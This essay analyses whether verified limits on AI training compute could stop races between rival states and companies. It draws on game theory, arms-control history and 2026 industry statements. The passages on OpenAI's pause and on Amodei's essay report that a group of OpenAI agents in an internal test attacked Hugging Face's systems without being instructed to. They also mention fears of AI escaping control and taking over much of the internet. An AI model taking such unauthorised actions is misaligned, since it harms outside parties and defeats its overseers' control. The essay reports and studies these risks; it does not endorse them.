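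A rival could use a verified agreement to get ahead. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, argued that a Soviet Union seeking superiority could rationally accept inspected limits on forces that new weapons were about to make unnecessary. An AI rival might likewise offer to cap the kind of training run it was about to abandon. Rivals can also leave whatever is hardest to check out of an agreement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty did this by exempting underground tests.

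Downs and colleagues used a model of tariffs to show why deep agreements are harder to sustain. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100%, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariffs again for some number of periods. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. States that can't or won't punish each other will therefore sign shallow agreements and keep them.

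The strategist Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that the hostility that makes states want arms control also makes it fail, and that arms control loses most of its importance once they are on good terms. Payne's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020) quotes his verdict that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". On this view, A and B could agree to inspections only once they were friendly enough not to need them.

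Gray's view differs from that of Downs and colleagues, who thought states could reach deeper agreements if they paid more attention to enforcement. It is also hard to test, because anyone can call an agreement unimportant after rivals have signed it, unless someone measured their hostility and plans before the negotiations. Gray's two cases leave out rivals who are hostile only because they are afraid, as they may be in an assurance game.

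Enemies can also share an interest in avoiding a cost. In *No Losers*, Perkovich cites a secret letter of January 1967 in which US president Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that building more missile defences and more missiles to defeat them would bring both countries "colossal costs" without making either much safer. Perkovich believes that restraint and political relations improve each other. But the letter began the process that led to the SALT agreements, which Downs and colleagues consider shallow. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Hostile states can therefore find something to agree on, but this example doesn't show how much they will give up.

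The main reply to the selection argument is that verification can affect which agreement rivals sign. Suppose A and B can choose between three limits, with R equal to 2 in each case. A stricter limit is worth more to both if they keep it (a higher C), but it also makes secret cheating more profitable (a higher T). The last column uses the earlier threshold formula.

| Limit | C | T | Chance of discovery and response needed |
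|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.5 | 2.6 | 17% |
| Moderate | 3 | 3.5 | 33% |
| Strict | 4 | 6 | 50% |

If a cheater has a 20% chance of facing a response, A and B can sustain only the mild limit. Better inspections that raised that chance to 60% would let them sustain the strict limit, which is worth 4 to each instead of 2.5. Both would comply fully under either limit, so a scholar who compared only compliance rates would wrongly conclude that the inspections had made no difference.

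Because of the selection problem, high compliance can't prove either the supporters' view that verification works or the sceptics' view that it does nothing. Cases in which compliance required a large sacrifice are more informative.

From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which cost money to install and took up cargo space, and ports could turn away or detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. Compliance became almost perfect, even though owners had strong reasons to avoid the expense.

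The tanker rules became easier to check and costlier to break at the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much either change would have achieved alone. Chayes and Chayes thought the likelihood of being caught could deter a violator even without sanctions, because it reduces what the violator expects to gain. Downs and colleagues considered greater transparency critical to the tanker rules' success, but thought it naive to rely on transparency alone where cheating brings large gains.

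### A prize too large to share

The sceptics' remaining argument is that rivals may not want the same things. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, denies that Washington, Moscow and Beijing have common objectives. He thinks China is building up its nuclear forces to expand its power at America's expense, so it is unlikely to trade them for stability. If governments also see AI as a way to gain power at each other's expense, inspections would only confirm that each is trying to win.

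*Some Simple Economics of AGI* expresses this kind of rivalry in a formula. Each state's security is

U = m − ψn

where m is its own AI capability, n is its rival's, and ψ (the Greek letter psi) is the rivalry coefficient, a positive number that measures how much the rival's capability harms it. The paper also considers the case in which work on alignment, meaning efforts to make AI systems act as people intend, slows the growth of capability. A state that pauses for safety then becomes less secure if its rival continues, and both end up doing as little alignment work as they can.

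Suppose restraint gives a state a capability of 1 and racing gives it 2. The payoffs are then C = 1 − ψ, T = 2 − ψ, R = 2 − 2ψ and S = 1 − 2ψ. Racing is better by exactly 1 whatever the rival does, so if A and B choose only once, information about the rival can't change either state's choice.

The formula is less discouraging when states can react. The paper requires only that ψ be positive, but the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is above 1. Below that, both states are more secure if both race than if both hold back, so they have no reason to agree to hold back unless they also count the risk of losing control of AI, which this formula omits. Above 1, the chance of discovery and response needed to deter a breakout is 1/ψ, which is two-thirds when ψ is 1.5 and one-third when ψ is 3. Fiercer rivalry makes inspections more useful in this case, because a state that dreads its rival's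 progress has more to lose by provoking it to race.

That result assumes the other side can catch up. Some advocates of racing expect the first state to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival permanently. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that if such an advantage is available and states can't cooperate, racing is one of the few ways left for them to protect themselves. An advantage this large raises the reward for cheating and can also make both sides prefer an open race to any agreement.

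In Aarne and Petrie's model, verification doesn't change what rivals do when both prefer racing to shared restraint. If shared restraint is worth 1, victory is worth U and the risk of catastrophe is x, each side's expected payoff from an even race is U(1 − x)/2. With no risk of catastrophe, both prefer the race whenever victory is worth more than twice as much as shared restraint, and they would turn down an agreement to hold back even if inspections were free and perfect.

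The strongest reply is that a shared risk of catastrophe lowers the value of winning. If U is 3, both sides prefer restraint once x exceeds one third. If U is 10, the top of Aarne and Petrie's range, x has to exceed 80%. The reply therefore works well for states with moderate ambitions that take the danger seriously. Very ambitious states would prefer restraint only if they believed that a race was likely to destroy them.

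Katzke and Futerman take the reply furthest. They argue that if political leaders generally understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of one "may be enforcement enough". They contrast this with the view of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on leaders sharing an understanding of the danger. An inspector can show A that B has stopped a training run, but can't show either of them how likely superintelligence is to escape control.

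Winning the AI race may also gain a state less than it seems. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The state could not rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

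Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a false belief in a decisive advantage could be as dangerous as a real advantage. Fearon's argument helps the case for verification only if governments believe it.

### Insufficient or useless

Iklé, like Downs and colleagues, gives good reasons to think verification is insufficient, meaning that it needs something else to work, such as a response that a cheater would fear. Many supporters of verification would agree. Gray's paradox and the decisive-advantage argument come closer to implying that it is useless, meaning that A and B would make the same choices with perfect inspections as with none.

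To show that verification is useless, sceptics have to rule out every way its findings could change what rivals do. They could do this by showing that both rivals prefer an open race to any limit they could agree on, or that at least one would race whatever it learned and whatever the consequences. Showing that nobody would punish a violation is not enough, because a rival that prefers shared restraint doesn't need the threat of punishment but may still need to know that the other side has stopped. Showing that past agreements were shallow is also not enough if better inspections would have allowed deeper ones.

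Supporters of verification must show that both rivals prefer some limit to a race, and that the limit would make them give up something they had planned. If either is tempted to cheat, supporters must also identify a response that the other would really carry out. The rivals' plans from before the agreement are therefore better evidence than their compliance afterwards. If rival A had scheduled a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP and cancelled it once rival B opened its data centres, the inspections probably changed what A did. A clean inspection report would not show whether the inspections were needed if A had never planned a run of that size.

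## The case that checking rivals can make a race worse

Inspections can do more harm than wasting A's and B's time and money. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run may learn where B is vulnerable, or that B is much closer to A than A had thought. The inspector may also report a violation that never happened.

### When no level of access suits both sides

The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, although agreements to hold back would have saved every state money. States are usually thought to avoid such agreements because each fears the others would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look anywhere. They argue that states refuse such open inspection because it would show the rival more than whether they were complying.

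In the model, B may secretly build up its arms while A watches for signs of this. In each round, A either offers B terms or takes costly action against it, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the terms and, if it accepts, whether to invest in arms. Monitoring makes A more likely to notice an investment, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

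An agreement therefore has to give A enough access to make it so likely to detect cheating that B gains nothing by cheating. But the access must not reveal so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more access than this limit allows, the transparency-security trade-off rules out any agreement.

A simplified version uses the earlier payoffs C = 4, T = 5 and R = 2, under which A must detect at least a third of breakouts to deter B. Suppose A could also use what its inspectors learned to start a race on better terms, which would raise its payoff from racing from 2 to 2 + vd, where d is the detection probability and v measures how much damaging information comes with detection. A keeps the agreement only if 2 + vd is at most 4, so d can't be above 2/v.

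| Damaging information, v | Lowest d that deters B | Highest d at which A keeps the agreement | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 33% | 50% | Yes |
| 8 | 33% | 25% | No |

Coe and Vaynman find that when v is 0, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can give A enough access to be nearly certain of catching any cheating. This assumes that enough access would reveal any violation, which is more plausible for missiles than for computations. They also find that B doesn't need to admit inspectors if A can learn enough from satellites and spies. Their main results still hold when both states can arm.

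B foresees the danger and refuses inspections, so the model explains why rivals make no agreement, not why they end up worse off. But refusing can also have consequences. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it still had weapons to hide.

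Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This assumes that Washington would have left Saddam Hussein alone once it was satisfied that he had no forbidden weapons, which is hard to establish. The case better supports the narrower point that a state with no forbidden weapons can look guilty because it is protecting something else. An AI agreement that treated every refusal to cooperate as a violation would risk repeating this mistake unless inspectors could offer B a safe way to comply.

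### Where AI data centres fall

The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly an owner could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and each visit exposes more if the technology is also highly integrated.

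| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections expose too much (warships) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Violations are hard to detect (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" with both problems (drones, cyber weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history, and only one of the five led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

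They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, because signs of military use would be hidden in code and AI would become part of many other systems. But they did not rate data centres and left components such as microprocessors out of their study. They also asked how to tell military from civilian uses, while A and B need to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work.

A large data centre is easy to recognise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes data centres and chips as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, but adds that research needs relatively few chips. The work inside a data centre is much harder to identify, and an owner can switch chips from serving users to training a model by loading different software.

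Civilian and military uses of compute are highly integrated. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the chips were. It could also use this information to learn how quickly the rival can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings support national security work.

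A limit on the number or size of data centres would therefore resemble a limit on warships, because a rival can count both from outside. A limit on what the chips compute, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, would fall in the dead zone.

A technology can move on these scales, though. In the early 1960s, Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and American analysts struggled to tell them apart. The Soviet Union later put its missiles in silos and built different rockets for space, which made them easier to distinguish. States accept inspectors at nuclear plants, despite their sensitivity, partly because the plants are separate from most other military activity. A and B could similarly confine their largest training runs to buildings used for nothing else. Inspectors would still learn about the training, but less about the activity around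 it. A and B would lose some flexibility in how they use their chips.

### What happens when rivals learn how close they are

Inspectors may also find out how good B's AI is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to examine whether this knowledge makes a race safer.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more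 than skimping on safety does.

These are the chances of disaster with two teams, according to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

| Enmity, e | Range of capability, μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about what they can do, so the last two columns are more relevant.

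If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. When μ is large, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be the safer case, as in the third row.

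In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a similar contest between two states. Their key quantity, decisiveness (m), measures how reliably a lead in performance brings victory. If m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. If m is 6, their formula gives a state a 65% chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 and a 95% chance with a lead of 0.5.

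In the model, states compete less when disclosure reveals a wide gap, because the laggard can't expect to catch up, but they cut back on safety to get ahead when it reveals that they are close. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Where luck matters a lot, a state gains little by giving up safety, even if its rival is close.

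Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production without showing what he had. Americans believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Real information might have calmed that race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik the same year as Khrushchev's boast, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival. The United States then made its delayed satellite project a priority again and launched a satellite four months later. Both examples fit the model, but other causes could also explain them.

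Anyone who expects a decisive advantage for the first state to build superintelligence is assuming that m is high. Telling close rivals how close they are is most dangerous when m is high.

But knowing how capable B is differs from knowing whether B has kept an agreement. Neither model includes an agreement, so states can respond to what they learn only by racing more or less carefully. The results apply if A learns that B's best AI system is almost as good as its own, but not if A learns only that B has trained nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could have different effects where agreements are possible, because each state could make its behaviour depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

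The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate fully. If A confirms that B kept to a limit, A also learns the largest run B could have made, and with detailed records A could see how far below the limit B stayed. Some agreements may require rivals to know who is ahead. *The IAEA Solution* models pacts in which a laggard gives up one technology in return for other discoveries from the leader. When the rewards for winning are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

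A successful limit could also narrow the gap between the rivals by holding back the leader while the laggard catches up. If the agreement then collapsed and the race was decisive, A and B would be in the position that is most dangerous in both models. This is a reason to report only whether B complied, and to plan for the end of the agreement.

### Doubt that leads to demands for more access

Daley describes how these problems could reinforce each other. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. The inspected country fears that its records will reveal more than whether it complied, so it hands over less, which leaves the other country with doubts. Politicians and security agencies there, whose approval the agreement needs, use those doubts to demand stronger proof, as opponents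 of a complete nuclear test ban once did. Stronger proof requires more intrusive access, which makes the inspected country more afraid of spying.

AI could speed up this cycle because software that finds a hidden training run in B's records can find other things there. A series of bare reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records, it might reveal when the laboratory expects to finish its next model. A can also store the reports and analyse them years later, so B has to consider what better, future software might find in them. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder.

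The steps are plausible, but Daley does not estimate how strong each one is. The cycle also need not continue indefinitely. If the certainty a new tool adds about compliance outweighs what the tool exposes, A may need less access than before. Such a tool would not help if A's politicians opposed the agreement for other reasons and raised their demands. Daley therefore suggests that the two countries test monitoring tools together before they settle their negotiating positions, and that they base new demands for access on tested evidence.

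### Most alarms may be false

Even a good test can produce mostly false accusations if cheating is rare. Suppose one rival checks 1,000 reports on another's data centres, and 2% of the reports conceal a violation. If the test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, it will flag 18 violations and 49 honest reports.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports concealing a violation | 18 | 2 | 20 |
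| Honest reports | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, or about 27%. If A went back to racing after every alarm, it would usually punish B for something B had not done.

Catching every violation would raise the share of alarms that are real only slightly, to 29%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. Successful deterrence would lower the share, because fewer reports would conceal a violation. If only 0.5% of reports did, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, about 8% of alarms would be real. With the same false-alarm rate and monthly checks, an honest B would also have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming that the errors were independent.

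Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but note that frequent ones would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state could be punished even if it complied.

A can treat an alarm as a reason to check again rather than as proof. If A ran a second, independent test with the same error rates on all 67 flagged cases, about 87% of those that failed both tests would be real violations. Requiring both failures would lower the share of violations caught from 90% to 81%. But a second test is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and A may need records that B had withheld to run such a test. The two sides would do better to agree on this extra access before an alarm makes each suspicious of the other's motives.

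### Revealing only the answer

Harack is more optimistic and argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. A needs only a yes or no answer on whether B broke the limit. If A learned nothing else, the trade-off would be much milder.

During talks on the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range land-based missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators later settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

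*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that AI has no equivalent of the radiation detectors used under that treaty, because no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. The objection is weaker against a limit on compute, since an inspector would need to establish only how much computation took place, not how the resulting model would behave.

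A and B could ask a third party to look at everything and report only whether each had complied. Both would have to trust it to report violations honestly. They would also have to trust it to keep spies out, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using a computer cluster whose security both sides can confirm. The cluster would process B's records and output little more than a finding on whether B had complied.

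Designers can also limit how much an inspector's questions reveal. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor in a protected part of a processor reads private files and answers questions about them. A limit on the number of questions keeps the leakage to about 80 bits per session, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is far too little to copy a modern AI model, but enough to reveal some short secrets. For example, fewer than 50 bits can give the location of a hidden data centre to within a square metre. The choice of questions therefore matters as much as their number, and A and B would also have to limit what an inspector could piece together from many sessions.

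Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stricter guarantee because they convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The system around the proof may still reveal other information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for checking the answers of commercial AI services, lists what it leaves visible, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its answers and the dates of model updates. Users of such services can already see much of this, but a government might not want a rival to see it for a military cluster. Proofs can also take a lot of computation to produce and check. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites limits on how quickly anyone can check certain computations, even when privacy doesn't matter.

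Equipment that both sides trust is hard to obtain, because each may suspect the other of tampering with it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side bring computers it trusts. Both sets would rerun samples of B's work, and the system would compare the results and control what either side learned from them. A and B would no longer need a chip they both trust, but they would still have to trust the arrangements that stop information from leaking.

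Researchers can measure some of the remaining leakage by attacking their own systems. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) trained an adversary to guess from a proof whether a particular example had been in a hidden batch of training data. Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He doubts that this solves the leakage problem for a whole agreement, where a hostile state could repeat its questions and combine the answers with other intelligence.

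The tools don't have to stop every leak. In the earlier example, an agreement was impossible when v was 8, but at any value up to 6, at least one level of inspection would suit both sides. To estimate v for a real agreement, B would have to give its own experts everything the system would release over several years and see how much damage they could plan with it.

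## What AI companies and governments have shown they want

Even with perfect inspections, A and B could still race if each would rather win than have both stop. Outsiders can't see these preferences directly, but they can look at what the rivals say and what they give up. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower development, and two of the companies delayed training runs. The statements should be judged separately from the delays, because a company that hoped to win could have made the statements while giving up almost nothing.

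Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and can't be held to it. Calls for a limit on everybody are particularly hard to interpret. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, shared restraint is better than a shared race (C is above R), so a company with either set of preferences would welcome a rule that bound its competitors as well as itself. The difference would show only after the competitors had stopped, when a company in an assurance game would stay at the limit too, while a company in a prisoner's dilemma would use the chance to get ahead.

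### Calls for a slower pace

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they thought that companies and governments might need a way to gain time, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

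Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several signers hold senior posts at competing companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The newsletter reports that critics quickly objected, suspecting the signers of virtue signalling, naivety about China, and seeking rules that would suit their own employers. Critics also pointed out that the industry could in theory stop the work on its own.

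That last objection is weaker than it looks, because a company that would gladly stop alongside its rivals may still have good reason not to stop alone, which is the situation the signers described. But a company that meant to cheat would describe its situation the same way, so we can't tell from the statement which kind of company is speaking.

Schulman gave a better reason for signing. He thought the statement would help make it common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, so that everyone would know it and know that the others did too. In an assurance game, rivals can keep racing only because each expects the others to race, and a public statement by senior people on both sides can start to change those expectations. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

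Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July, during an internal test, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, although the test had not called for an attack. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

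His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed only to letting the outside evaluators check it, which Amodei described as the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable. It had not yet accepted any limit for them to check compliance with.

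OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

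The companies may have agreed this quickly because they had all privately wanted to slow down, and each had believed the others did not until one spoke up. They may also have been responding to public pressure. Murphy (2026) notes in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that an Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier, accusing industry leaders of "gambling with our lives". Musk's three-word reply committed SpaceX to nothing. Altman's reply meant more because he also promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators, and two months later it announced agreements with four organisations.

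### What the companies gave up

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work before Amodei published his plan. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety.

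OpenAI did this without a promise from any competitor, so it was willing to hold back alone for a while. The simpler explanation is that its own systems had become dangerous to it, though it may have cared about more than winning. A company whose models break out of their test environment and attack another firm has good reasons to fix the problem, whatever its rivals are doing. The incident lowered T, the value of racing alone, as Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to do for states. The effect may last only until OpenAI believes it has fixed the fault.

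Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law and described what Anthropic would do voluntarily in the meantime. The company put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it.

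Parekh puts the delay at six weeks or more and reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Parekh also reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

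Amodei believes the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice, because it would use up about half of a three-month lead. But investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much a delay hurts a company.

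The proposed law includes a waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model. For 60 to 90 days at first, the company could not use that model to make future models more capable, and a qualified government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that loss of control by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days if every company observed it and made no progress during the waits. Häggström thinks six generations may well be too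 many, in which case both delays would be shorter.

He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to do the same. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, unconditionally. He in effect ranks restraining alone (S) above joining a race (R). By that ranking, Anthropic should stop regardless of what OpenAI does, and it needs no evidence about OpenAI first. Amodei, by contrast, considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first and because he believes that people can build AI safely.

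Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own and says it wants a rule under which everyone waits 60 to 90. The difference suggests that a reliable promise from its competitors might persuade it to wait another 46 to 76 days. A company in an assurance game would want such a rule, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rule would hold its rivals back. Anthropic's support therefore doesn't show whether it would keep to the longer wait if it could secretly break the rule.

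The table sorts the companies' words and acts by what they cost and whether they depended on anyone else.

| Statement or act | Cost to the company | Depends on rivals? | A claim about compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's and Musk's endorsements | Almost none | No | No |
| OpenAI's pause and its hold on its largest run | Lost training time | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | No | Yes |
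| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks of faster research per model | No | Partly |
| The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | None until it becomes law | Yes | Partly |

The 14-day wait is only partly a claim about compute because it restricts what researchers can use a model for. The rule lets them use it to look for security flaws but not to design a better model, though the same model can do both on the same chips.

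Even the clearer claims about compute are hard for a rival to check. A company that delays one large run can use its chips just as heavily to serve customers or run smaller experiments that also improve its models. A rival would also have to know that the company had planned the run. Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements applies here, because a company gives up nothing by postponing work that was going to be late anyway. Anthropic's announcement is unusual in naming the original month, but its competitors have no other evidence of that date.

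The most informative evidence would be how one company behaved while another was holding back. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, and Anthropic announced its own training delay 15 weeks later. Anthropic may have been taking advantage of the pause in the meantime. But it also couldn't be sure how much OpenAI had slowed down, so it may have carried on even if it wanted shared restraint. The episode therefore fits both games, and verified information about OpenAI's pause would have made it much easier to interpret.

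The companies also differed on going public. OpenAI said that it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work, Huamani and Chan report. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in what the Associated Press (November 2026) called the biggest IPO ever. In September, Karpf (2026) had written in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The sale gives Anthropic many new owners who expect it to grow, which may make a long delay harder to defend, though it does not show that the company would break a shared limit.

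Amodei's argument for keeping Anthropic in front is that a leading company can set off a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says he has asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then became more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic must race towards superintelligence to make it work, which pushes its rivals to race as well. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. If safety practices spread only from the leader, a company that sincerely wants everyone to be careful may still be reluctant to give up first place.

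### Two companies under one government

American companies share a government, which can make restraint in their interest even if they have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose again that C = 4, T = 5, R = 2 and S = 0, and that a regulator punishes any company it catches racing. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the punishment.

| Expected penalty | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Resulting game |
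|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Assurance game |
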